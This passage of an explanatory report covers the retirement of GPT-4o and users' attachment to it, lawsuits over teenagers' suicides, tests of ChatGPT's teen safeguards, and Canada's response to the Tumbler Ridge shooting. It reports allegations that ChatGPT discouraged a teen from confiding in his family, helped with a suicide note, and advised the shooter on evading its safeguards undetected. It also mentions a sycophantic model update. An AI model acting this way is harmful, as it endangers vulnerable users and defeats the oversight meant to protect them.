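On 22 January 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-5.2, its newest model, a more conversational default personality. A week later it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. Newer models had settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

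Clubic works this out at about 800,000 people. The percentage also understates demand among people who could choose between models, because only paying subscribers had that option, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026).

La Opinión's *Adiós a ChatGPT 4o* (2026) reported that a petition to keep the model had passed 21,000 signatures by 16 February. Some users in China threatened to cancel their subscriptions, and others reportedly wrote to Microsoft and SoftBank, two of OpenAI's investors, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. This time OpenAI went ahead with retiring the model, though business and education customers kept access to it until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for particular tasks.

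Developers could still use some versions of GPT-4o through the API, which connects other software to the model. On 11 October, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that the campaign was continuing and that the oldest of these versions was due to end on 23 October. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) says GPT-4o will be removed from the API on 14 January 2027. One supporter has proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights as an archive. Campaigners could then keep the model permanently, but OpenAI could never add another safeguard to the copies.

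### What the protesters said

Lai studied the first wave of protest in 1,482 English posts written on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described dependence on it for work or other practical purposes. About 6% did both. One user, who called the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another described the loss of GPT-4o without notice as a huge blow to a creative business.

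Lai also found that 27.7% of posts that mentioned losing the choice of model made demands about rights or consent, compared with 14.9% of other posts. Among the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", 51.6% did. Posts that complained clearly about lost choice were not significantly more likely to express grief. This is only a correlation, and 31 posts are very few, but people may have been objecting both to losing a companion and to having no say in it.

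*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a later and much larger study, collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted them by topic, reason and demand. Among posts that made a demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% wanted access to GPT-4o, and 21% opposed changes to the model's behaviour, including routing and safety mechanisms. Trust and the relationship with the model were the most common reason for keeping it, at 37% of posts that gave a reason, and 28% said no other model was an adequate substitute.

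*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) instead interprets the protest as grief over a broken attachment, not a rational assessment of lost capability. Attachment was clearly important, but the posts that Lai and Wu collected also contain practical complaints and objections to the process, which a company could address without restoring the model. Wu's percentages are less certain than they look, because the checks on the sorting covered only the reasons, on a sample of 200 posts with one human coder.

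Neither study describes GPT-4o's users as a whole. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270. Both studies leave out people who were content with GPT-5 and people who were upset but didn't post.

### How attachment becomes an obstacle

Someone who talks to a chatbot for hours about private troubles is more exposed to its faults than someone who asks it for recipes, and probably also loses more when it changes. De Freitas and colleagues describe typical Replika users as including people who have few offline friends or are going through hard times. In a further experiment, they found that users who had invested more in a companion mourned more when it changed. The users a safeguard is meant to protect may therefore be the most likely to oppose it.

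None of these studies followed individual users to find out whether the most attached were also the most harmed. Some users may have benefited. One user in Lai's sample credited GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression, and other research has found that companion chatbots reduce loneliness. A developer can judge from the strength of a user's protest how much the chatbot mattered to them, but not whether it was doing them good.

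The protest also threatens the company's income. Luka depended on subscriptions and gained most of its customers through word of mouth, so 321 posts about refunds in its own fan forums were a serious warning. At OpenAI, only paying customers could choose GPT-4o after August. People who benefit from a safeguard put no such pressure on the company, because someone who gets a better answer during a crisis doesn't know what the old model would have written and has no reason to thank anyone for the change. The main pressure for safeguards came from lawsuits over the deaths of users, some of whom had discussed suicide with GPT-4o at length.

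*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that developers effectively lose the chance to control a model's behaviour once users' attachment has spread. The April update fits this idea, since OpenAI withdrew it before attachment could form. The retirement in February 2026 counts against a strict version of it, because OpenAI went ahead when the protest was, by Wu's count, at its largest. Between August and February, however, the number of people using GPT-4o had fallen, OpenAI had given newer models some of its warmth, users had received notice and the company had come to face lawsuits. Because all of this changed over the same period, it is impossible to say which change mattered most. Attachment had evidently made retiring the model slower and harder, but not impossible.

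### Ways to soften the change

The best evidence on reducing users' distress comes from another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine that an update had made their companion cold and uninterested in them. The average mourning rating was 51 out of 100, but 39 when the company offered a way back to the old version (d = 0.44). Among people whose companion had not changed, the average was 8 without the offer and 16 with it, perhaps because the offer made them suspect a hidden change.

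The option helped, but people were still much worse off than they would have been without the update. Participants were reacting to an imagined event, and most had no subscription. The Reddit posts the researchers collected end in February 2023, before Luka brought back the old Replika, so they cannot show whether the real restoration worked as well.

Letting users return to the old version also removes the safeguard for everyone who does so. Luka limited this by excluding new users, so that no one else could become attached to the old version and the group using it could only shrink. A developer can accept this compromise more easily for sexual role-play between a chatbot and an adult than for a model that handles suicidal users badly. Experiments on mourning can't determine how much risk adults may choose for themselves, because that is a moral question.

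The most common proposal is to notify users of changes. Wu recommends that developers disclose major changes, allow a reasonable transition and offer some way to preserve a model after its service ends. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models and a way for users to carry parts of the relationship over to a new one. Lai also cites earlier research that found people adapt better to software changes when they can opt in than when a company imposes them.

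Neither Lai nor Wu tested whether notice reduces distress. GPT-4o offers a rough comparison, since users had no warning in August 2025 and 15 days' warning in February 2026, and the second announcement produced more posts. Notice gives people time to organise, but also to move their work and say goodbye, as one user in Lai's sample wished to have done, so it could ease the loss while making the protest bigger. It also keeps a faulty model in use for the whole notice period, so OpenAI could hardly have given two weeks' warning before it withdrew the sycophantic update.

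Exporting conversations would preserve a shared history without leaving the old model running. Lai describes earlier research by Jaime Banks, which found that some users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down, tried to recreate their companion on another service. This was possible for people who felt their companion could be moved. Exporting conversations would help less if someone believed, as Rui's user did, that the companion existed only in GPT-4o.

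OpenAI responded by making the newer models warmer and letting users adjust the tone. This could restore the manner people missed without the behaviour that put some of them at risk. It is uncertain how far the two can be separated, because the warmth users asked for may also have helped make some of them dependent.

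## Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths at Character.AI and OpenAI

Parents of teenagers who died have asked courts to hold AI developers responsible for how their chatbots behaved. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the developer of Character.AI, in 2024, and Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in 2025. Neither case had reached a verdict by December 2026, but both companies changed how they treat minors while the suits were under way.

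### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app in which people talk to invented characters, many of them made by users. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia sued the company behind the app in a Florida federal court on 22 October 2024. She alleged that her son had grown intensely attached to one of its chatbots and had told it about suicidal thoughts. She accused the company of marketing a dangerous and untested product without adequate safeguards. She also sued its founders and Google, which had rehired them and licensed the company's technology.

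Character.AI announced new safeguards the same day, including a pop-up that directed users to a suicide prevention line and a notice after an hour of use. In December, days after families in Texas had also sued, it announced a separate model for teenagers. In March 2025 it introduced a weekly summary that showed parents how much time a teenager spent in the app but not what the conversations contained. *AI Companions Decoded* (2025), published in April by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, concluded that nobody under 18 should use companion chatbots.

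Character.AI asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, covered its chatbots' output because users have a right to receive speech. If she had agreed, the case might have ended before anyone examined the app's design. In May 2025 she wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. She let the product-liability claims continue where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, and not the ideas its characters expressed. The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

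On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, with a limit of two hours a day until then. Teenagers could still use the app to make stories and videos with its characters. The ban took effect 13 months after Garcia sued and almost seven months after Common Sense Media called for minors to stay off such apps.

Garcia's suit was one of several pressures on the company. In the seven weeks before the announcement, more families sued, a federal agency demanded information about the company's treatment of minors, California passed a law on companion chatbots, and two senators proposed banning such products for minors. The company also stood to lose less than most would, since by its own account minors made up less than a tenth of its users.

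In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, along with families who had sued in Texas, Colorado and New York. They did not publish the terms.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone, and on 26 August they sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco. The claims were wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The parents alleged that ChatGPT had given their son harmful information, discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him with a suicide note. They also alleged that OpenAI's monitoring system had repeatedly flagged his messages but no one stepped in, and that the company had the means to stop such conversations because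 it already used them to stop requests for copyrighted material.

Besides money, the Raines wanted a court order requiring age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about self-harm. OpenAI introduced versions of the first two without an order. On the day of the suit, it acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations and said it planned to add parental controls. It released them 34 days later, on 29 September.

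Parents who link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's can block access at certain hours and turn off features such as voice and memory, according to PhoneArena's *OpenAI just added something to ChatGPT that's been missing since day one* (2025). Linked teenagers also get stricter rules on graphic content and role-play. If the system detects signs of self-harm, staff review the case and may alert the parent. The teenager must accept the link and can end it, but the parent is then notified. OpenAI said it had consulted Common Sense Media and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were then reviewing its restructuring plans.

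In January 2026 OpenAI began using age prediction to place suspected minors under the stricter rules, even if they had registered as adults. Its model uses factors such as the age of the account, hours of use, topics of conversation and any age the user has mentioned. Adults misclassified as minors can regain full access by proving their age to an outside identity service. On 18 August OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens, a set of prompts, classifiers and settings for users aged 13 to 17 that includes alerts to parents about eating disorders.

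| Company | Safeguard | Date | Time since the suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Crisis pop-up and time notice | October 2024 | Announced the same day |
| Character.AI | Separate model for teenagers | December 2024 | About 7 weeks |
| Character.AI | Weekly summary for parents | March 2025 | 5 months |
| Character.AI | End of open-ended chat for under-18s | November 2025 | 13 months |
| OpenAI | Parental controls | September 2025 | 34 days |
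| OpenAI | Age prediction | January 2026 | About 5 months |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT for Teens | August 2026 | Almost 12 months |

Both companies began with warnings and tools for parents, and took longer to introduce measures that changed what teenagers could do. Some of this work must have begun before the lawsuits, because even a pop-up takes time to design and test. The lawsuits may have affected the timing of those first announcements more than their content.

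OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam's death in its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit. It argued that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis resources and people he trusted, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he had broken its terms of use. It also argued that he had got around warnings by pretending to be creating a character. This last argument may help OpenAI in court, but if it is true, a 16-year-old could get around the safeguard by giving a false reason for his questions.

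A judge has since grouped the Raines' case with similar ones in San Francisco. The group has 13 cases according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), but 12 according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families were still litigating there on 1 December 2026.

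Safeguards for minors would not help many of these plaintiffs. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the request to group the first eight cases. Five of those cases concerned deaths, and three of the people who died were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48. Even with parental controls and accurate age prediction, all three would have had the ordinary version of ChatGPT.

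### How a suit creates pressure before a verdict

Under strict product liability, a company can owe damages for harm caused by a defect in its product, even if it took reasonable care. The defect can be a flawed design or a missing warning. In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. In both kinds of case, plaintiffs usually try to identify a feasible change that would have prevented the harm, so their complaints publicly list the safeguards that were missing.

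OpenAI disputes that product liability applies at all. In October 2026, it told a Florida federal court hearing suits over a mass shooting that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, much less a defective one (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The same argument would help OpenAI against the Raines, but it would not defeat their negligence claim.

If a case survives early attempts to dismiss it, the two sides can demand documents from each other and question witnesses under oath. Plaintiffs can use this stage, called discovery, to obtain records that no outside auditor sees, such as internal test results, flagged messages and staff arguments over a release date. The judge in San Francisco grouped the cases partly to handle shared discovery. Courts often keep such material confidential, so executives may feel pressure from it long before the public sees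 it.

Discovery also puts pressure on the plaintiffs. OpenAI asked the Raines for footage of Adam's memorial services and a list of everyone who attended. Their lawyer called the requests "despicable". A family with less determination or money might have settled or given up at that point.

Publicity harms the company from the day a lawsuit is filed. Garcia and the Raines testified before Congress in September 2025, three weeks after the Raines had sued, and lawmakers and journalists could quote the conversations without waiting for a court to decide who was to blame. Insurers act more slowly. An insurer that has to pay for a defence or a settlement can raise its price, exclude chatbot claims from the next policy or require better safeguards. Policies are rarely public, so it is hard to tell whether insurers influenced either company.

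A developer can reduce the risk of further suits by adding a safeguard while the first is still pending, and US evidence rules generally prevent a plaintiff from using the change to prove fault. But the developer can also pay to settle the suit and leave the product unchanged.

A settlement is a contract in which the plaintiff normally drops the claims in return for money, and the court makes no finding about the product. The developer doesn't have to change the product unless the parties write a safeguard into the contract. Even then, usually only the parties can enforce that term, and a confidentiality clause can prevent outsiders from learning that it exists. A settlement that a judge turns into a court order gives stronger protection, because the court can punish a breach.

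Character.AI removed open-ended chat for minors six weeks before the settlement became public. No published settlement term requires the company to keep that restriction. It has good reasons to keep it, including new laws and the threat of further suits, but other families can't rely on Garcia's settlement if the company lifts the restriction.

### The attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission

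State attorneys general enforce consumer-protection law and can ask a court to order a company to change its practices. On 25 August 2025, the day before the Raines sued, 44 of them wrote to a dozen AI companies about sexual and other harmful conversations with children. They warned that they would hold companies accountable for knowingly harming children, but did not specify which safeguards to add.

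In December 2025, 42 attorneys general sent a second, far more specific letter about chatbots that flatter users or reinforce their delusions. They asked 13 companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to safeguards including tests before release, independent audits, recall procedures, and notices to users whom a chatbot had exposed to harmful output. The specific requests and deadline made it easier to criticise a company that didn't respond, but missing the deadline was not in itself illegal.

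On 8 January, Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI, accusing it under consumer-protection law of endangering children and misleading the public about safety. The company had removed open-ended chat for minors more than six weeks earlier, but removing a feature only limits future harm and does not cancel liability for what happened before.

Meanwhile, in September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, had ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they tested their chatbots for harm to minors, enforced age limits and made money from engagement. The companies had to answer, but the orders did not require them to change their products. In June 2026 a group of states sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence that a court can enforce. Florida sued the company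 the same month.

On 14 October 2026 eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the suits share lawyers and long passages of text, and that their main charge is that OpenAI claimed without foundation that its products were safe. This charge helps the states, because a family like the Raines must connect a defect to one death, whereas a state suing over deception can usually concentrate on what the company told the public.

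OpenAI answered that its protections for young users were "industry-leading" and that it would keep adding safeguards. It also wanted states to make policy for the entire industry, "not just one company", according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Industry-wide policy has some merit, since a teenager who finds ChatGPT too strict can switch to a rival. But the states allege that OpenAI misdescribed its own product, and OpenAI could correct any misdescription without waiting for its competitors.

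The states have reason to expect money from such suits. Newsroom America reports that Meta paid $942 million over similar consumer-protection claims about social media. The risk of paying that much would give OpenAI a strong incentive to settle, but whether a settlement also led to better safeguards would depend on its terms.

### Whether the safeguards for teenagers work

The most detailed public test is Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), released on 7 October by the group's Youth AI Safety Institute. The testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August launch and half after, on accounts with stated ages of 13 to 17. They rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for minors and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safer.

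Testers checked ChatGPT's alerts to parents by creating more than a dozen free accounts with no history and linking each to a parent's account. On every account, a tester played a teenager in crisis over suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder, for periods ranging from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert. OpenAI's head of youth and families told Engadget, in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, that the company aims to notify a parent within an hour of the prompt, after an employee has reviewed it.

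Two accounts with weeks of test conversations produced only four alerts between them. Psychiatrists judged that 541 of the 990 prompts on the first account, tested before the launch, called for a crisis resource. Two alerts arrived, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. On the second account, tested after the launch, 251 of 450 prompts met the same standard, and two alerts arrived, both within an hour. Neither of those two alerts gave the time of the conversation, and no more arrived as the testers kept discussing the same subjects.

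OpenAI replied that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded" before the parental controls were fully active. It told the institute that alerts can work only after parent and teenager accounts have been linked for about three hours, a condition it added to its help page only after reviewing a draft of the report. Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* reports that the institute had confirmed with OpenAI before testing that the new features were fully launched, but a launched feature could still be inactive for newly linked accounts. The institute's stronger reply is that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alert.

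OpenAI's objection is serious for recently linked accounts but weak for those linked earlier. Its own records should show which conversations its system flagged and when, so it could give a definite answer instead of saying "may have." Even if the delay explains every missing alert, a parent who links accounts one evening because they are worried has no protection for the first three hours, and before October the help page did not warn of this.

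The institute concluded that alerts probably depend more on an account's history than on a message's severity, but four alerts are too few to support that conclusion. The accounts that produced alerts were paid and the new accounts were free, so subscription type could also explain the difference, as could the age of the link or the number of prompts. OpenAI may also have deliberately set a high threshold, since a false alarm can damage a teenager's trust and a correct alert can reach an abusive parent.

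The three-hour delay did not affect ChatGPT's answers. The institute wrote 390 mental-health prompts, and three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 warranted a crisis resource. Testers submitted the prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds, before and after the launch.

| Content of the answer | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
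| General medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts and could be chance, since a chatbot's answers vary. Hotline referrals fell more overall, but the change varied widely by topic. The referral rate fell from 63% to 3% on depression prompts and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm prompts, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use prompts. ChatGPT also gave crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder that the psychiatrists thought did not need them.

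The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so these figures can't show that the teenage settings caused the decline. The institute also did not measure how closely its scorers agreed. But a parent whose child gets a worse answer cares little about which component was responsible. About a quarter of the answers included none of the three resources, which is too many for a product that OpenAI advertised as having stronger protections.

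Some safeguards worked. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play, and the clinical reviewers considered much of its advice sound, particularly on eating disorders. But age prediction never moved accounts registered to adults to the teenage version over many days of testing, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. New test accounts may lack the patterns of use that help the model identify a child, but the user's stated age is also supposed to be one of its signals.

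Common Sense Media is not neutral, though its ties could bias it in different directions. It sponsored Adam's Law, a California statute named after Adam Raine that takes effect in July 2027 and that OpenAI endorsed. The OpenAI Foundation helps fund the institute, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). OpenAI saw a draft and could correct facts but had no control over the conclusions.

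Oregon sued OpenAI on 17 November for at least $2 billion. Its complaint cites the test's finding that ChatGPT for Teens offered no resource in a quarter of the cases that warranted one, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). OpenAI will be able to challenge the test's method in court, and the state can use discovery to ask for the alert records that the institute never had.

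## Canada's demands on OpenAI after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 in northern British Columbia, and then killed herself. Eight months earlier OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT over conversations about gun violence but had not told the police. Canada's federal ministers wanted the company to handle such cases differently. The US states that sued OpenAI could rely on consumer-protection law, but the ministers had no statute requiring chatbot companies to report dangerous users. They used informal government pressure, meaning meetings, public criticism or threats of legislation without a legal order.

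### The decision in June 2025

An automated system flagged the account in June 2025, and human reviewers at OpenAI considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to report her. OpenAI closed the account but did not call the police. O'Leary (2026), its vice-president of global policy, later wrote to the Canadian government that the company had not done so because it saw no "credible and imminent planning", which its threshold for reporting a user to the police required.

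Some OpenAI employees had recommended alerting the police, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation cited in Western Standard's *Tumbler Ridge shooter allegedly used ChatGPT to alter gun parts*. British Columbia later alleged in a lawsuit that the reviewers who read the chats thought the user posed a credible risk and recommended a referral, but that OpenAI's leadership declined because the case fell short of a "higher threshold", as Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports. Lawyers for victims' families say the company kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands", according to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*. No court has ruled on these allegations. If the province is right, better criteria for reviewers would not have been enough, because OpenAI's leadership overruled the reviewers.

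The shooter kept using ChatGPT after the ban through a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police had named her. The magazine Mother Jones obtained conversations from the months before the shooting and reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT had advised her on getting around its safeguards without being flagged, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026). A lower referral threshold would have helped with the first account, but it could have helped with the second only if OpenAI had recognised its owner or flagged the new conversations.

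### From the ministers' meeting to the call with Altman

The Wall Street Journal revealed the ban 11 days after the shooting. Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa, where they met him and the ministers of justice, public safety and culture on 24 February. The ministers said afterwards that they were "disappointed" and expected to hear of concrete actions within days, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. Sean Fraser, the justice minister, threatened new legislation unless the company quickly changed its approach.

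O'Leary answered on Thursday. She promised to keep revising the referral criteria with Canadian officials and experts, to set up a direct contact for Canadian police, to point distressed users to local help, and to get better at catching banned users who return. She also disclosed the second account. She wrote that under its current criteria, OpenAI would report the account it had banned in June if it discovered that account today.

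Solomon replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying this out, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. He spoke to Altman by video on 4 March. Most of what he announced afterwards closely mirrored the letter, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. Solomon said that Altman had gone beyond the letter by agreeing to review old cases under the new criteria and to provide a report on OpenAI's systems for identifying high-risk and repeat offenders. OpenAI would also assess how Canadian experts could take part in reviewing high-risk cases involving Canadian users, but it did not commit to including them. Solomon planned to ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal body that studies AI risks, to examine the company's report.

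### Promises and confirmed changes

OpenAI published a fuller description of its methods on 28 April in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The table compares Canada's demands with the company's promises and the public evidence of change.

| Demand | Promise | Evidence of a change |
|---|---|---|
| A better referral threshold | Keep revising the criteria with Canadian officials and experts | OpenAI says it had already loosened them before the ministers' meeting |
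| A direct contact for Canadian police | Set one up | OpenAI did not mention one when it described its referral process in April |
| Detection of banned users who return | Strengthen the system and report on it to Solomon | In April OpenAI described steps to stop new accounts but gave no results |
| Review of old flagged cases | Altman agreed, according to Solomon | OpenAI did not specifically confirm the agreement |
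| Local help for users in distress | Direct them to services in their own region | OpenAI wrote in April that ChatGPT offers local crisis resources |

The change to the threshold matters most, but the ministers can claim the least credit for it. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in outside experts "several months ago" and made its criteria more flexible, so that a conversation no longer had to reveal the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to see a risk of imminent violence. If her account is accurate, OpenAI made this change before any minister asked for it. Global News asked the company exactly when the new criteria took effect, but it did not answer. The April post describes the criteria in almost the same way as O'Leary's letter, so there is little sign that the meeting led to any further loosening.

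Outsiders also cannot test her claim that OpenAI would now report the June account. Anyone who reads those conversations today knows what the user later did, which a reviewer in June 2025 did not know.

*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon wanted OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year. This demand was new, and it was sensible because loosening the threshold for new cases does nothing about people the company has already banned but not reported. Solomon said Altman had told him that reassessments were already under way, but the company would not comment on the request. Its spokesperson told BetaKit about other steps discussed on the call and did not specifically confirm this one. OpenAI apparently adopted its new criteria some months before the shooting. If it had immediately applied them to old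 bans, it might have reported the shooter in time, though nobody can know what the police would have done.

### Why the ministers obtained promises

Canada's privacy law did not require companies to report troubling behaviour to the police, but the government was preparing new bills on privacy and online harms. Solomon said he would let OpenAI explain its actions before the government turned to legislation. David Eby, then premier of British Columbia, wanted a national minimum standard for reporting, and the opposition Conservatives were willing to work on a bill if it protected free speech, according to The Logic. OpenAI therefore had a reason to look cooperative while the rules were undecided, since it could reasonably expect a voluntary reporting threshold to suit it better than one Parliament wrote.

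A public refusal would also have hurt OpenAI. The killings were among the deadliest in Canadian history, and the company had admitted that it knew of the shooter's account. It also wanted to expand in Canada. The day after the shooting, its officials had attended a previously arranged meeting with a representative of the British Columbia government to discuss opening an office in the country.

The promises required little of OpenAI. It did not have to retrain a model or withdraw a feature, and several of the promises were to continue work it said it had already begun. The company also did not need a new legal basis for reporting more users. According to Tom's Hardware, its privacy policy for Canada already allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public, but left the decision to OpenAI.

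The threat of legislation weakened as the months passed. Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge* reported that Solomon said on 30 April that the government had to "first see what's in there before we can regulate". The government had not decided whether its online harms bill would cover chatbots. Ottawa was waiting for OpenAI's information before it wrote a law, but the prospect of a law was its main means of getting that information, so OpenAI had little to gain by hurrying.

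### Why the promises were hard to check

Solomon announced on 10 April that the AI Safety Institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols and was working on a report, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). But on 30 April he said the institute was still working out "exactly what they're going to get", and that the talks covered sensitive information about algorithms. He called the company's enforcement threshold a "black box". A regulator with the power to demand documents would have had less to negotiate. OpenAI also had no office in Canada at the time, and the country's privacy commissioner has said that this makes foreign technology companies difficult to investigate.

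The institute would have learned only part of what it needed from written protocols, because two reviewers can read "imminent and credible risk" differently and both believe they are following the rule. With the looser wording, reviewers probably catch more dangerous users, but they also have to rely more on judgement. To check how OpenAI applies it, the institute would need to compare the company's decisions in a sample of past cases, including some it decided not to refer, with those of independent experts. Most of those cases would involve people who had committed no crime, so the check would require strict privacy rules.

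OpenAI released the first public figure on 30 October, announcing that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline, so the total could reflect a lower threshold, more users, better detection or more violence. OpenAI also gave no breakdown, so it is impossible to tell how many referrals concerned Canadians or whether any came from the review of old cases that Solomon had announced.

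### An invented example: finding one user in a million

Even if OpenAI opened all its files, a more basic difficulty would remain. People who plan violence are so rare among a chatbot's users that even an accurate detector will mostly flag harmless people. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users and one in a million of them, or 1,200 people, is planning violence. Over a year, a detector catches 99% of these people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,188 of the 1,200, along with about 1.2 million harmless users. Only about 0.1% of the flagged users would be dangerous, so if the company reported every flag, the police would receive about a thousand false reports for each true one.

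Human review improves these odds, but at ten minutes per case it would take about 200,000 hours, a year's work for some 110 full-time employees. If reviewers correctly dismiss 99% of the harmless users and keep 90% of the dangerous ones, about 12,000 harmless people and 1,069 dangerous ones remain. One in twelve of those left is then dangerous.

The company could then apply a strict threshold and report only users who have revealed a target, a means and a time. Suppose 30% of the remaining dangerous users meet this threshold, along with 1% of the harmless ones, perhaps because they were writing realistic fiction.

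| Stage | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,200 | about 1.2 billion | 0.0001% |
| After the detector | 1,188 | about 1.2 million | 0.1% |
| After human review | 1,069 | about 12,000 | 8% |
| After a strict threshold | 321 | about 120 | 73% |

The police now receive about 440 reports, nearly three-quarters of them correct. But the company has failed to report 748 people whom its reviewers had rightly kept as possible dangers. The June 2025 account may have been such a case, if British Columbia's version of the internal discussion is accurate.

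Dropping the strict threshold would send those 748 people back to the police, along with almost 12,000 harmless users and their private conversations. This is the core of the privacy objection to police referral, and it also makes the families' allegation about "reporting thousands" numerically plausible, whatever OpenAI's motive was. A company can choose a middle course by considering more of the context. OpenAI's April post describes a second, deeper investigation for a small share of flagged cases, with mental health and behavioural experts helping on the hard ones. This stage is useful if the experts separate dangerous from harmless users better than the first reviewers did, but if they only demand more proof, they repeat the trade-off in the last row.

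A better detector, with a tenth as many false alarms, would still flag 120,000 harmless people in this example, about a hundred for each dangerous one. Even the lowest threshold applies only to conversations the company has noticed.

### British Columbia's lawsuit

The province decided to require action after OpenAI's promises failed to satisfy it. Altman apologised to Tumbler Ridge in April for not alerting the police. Sharma (2026), then the province's attorney general, said in a statement supporting new claims by the families that the commitments made by Altman and O'Leary had "yet to be matched by meaningful action for the people most affected".

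On 21 September British Columbia and the local school district sued OpenAI and Altman in a US federal court in San Francisco. They accuse the defendants of negligence, supplying a defective product and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting", according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. They want damages, including the cost of a new school, and an injunction that could require changes to ChatGPT, something the ministers in Ottawa could not order.

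The province also criticises how OpenAI designed ChatGPT to answer. Its complaint cites the Model Spec, OpenAI's written guidelines for its models' behaviour, which included the instruction to "assume best intentions". The province says OpenAI added an anti-violence "red line" to the guidelines only in December 2025. An earlier report to the police would not have fixed this alleged defect, which could affect users whose conversations no reviewer ever sees.

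OpenAI had already asked the court to dismiss the families' suits, arguing that a court in British Columbia should hear them. Gulf News notes that Canadian damages would probably be much smaller. Sharma answered that the decision not to report had been made in California. Her party has since lost power in the province, and in November she called on the incoming premier, Lorne Doerkson, to confirm that his government would continue the suit.

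### The October rules on violence

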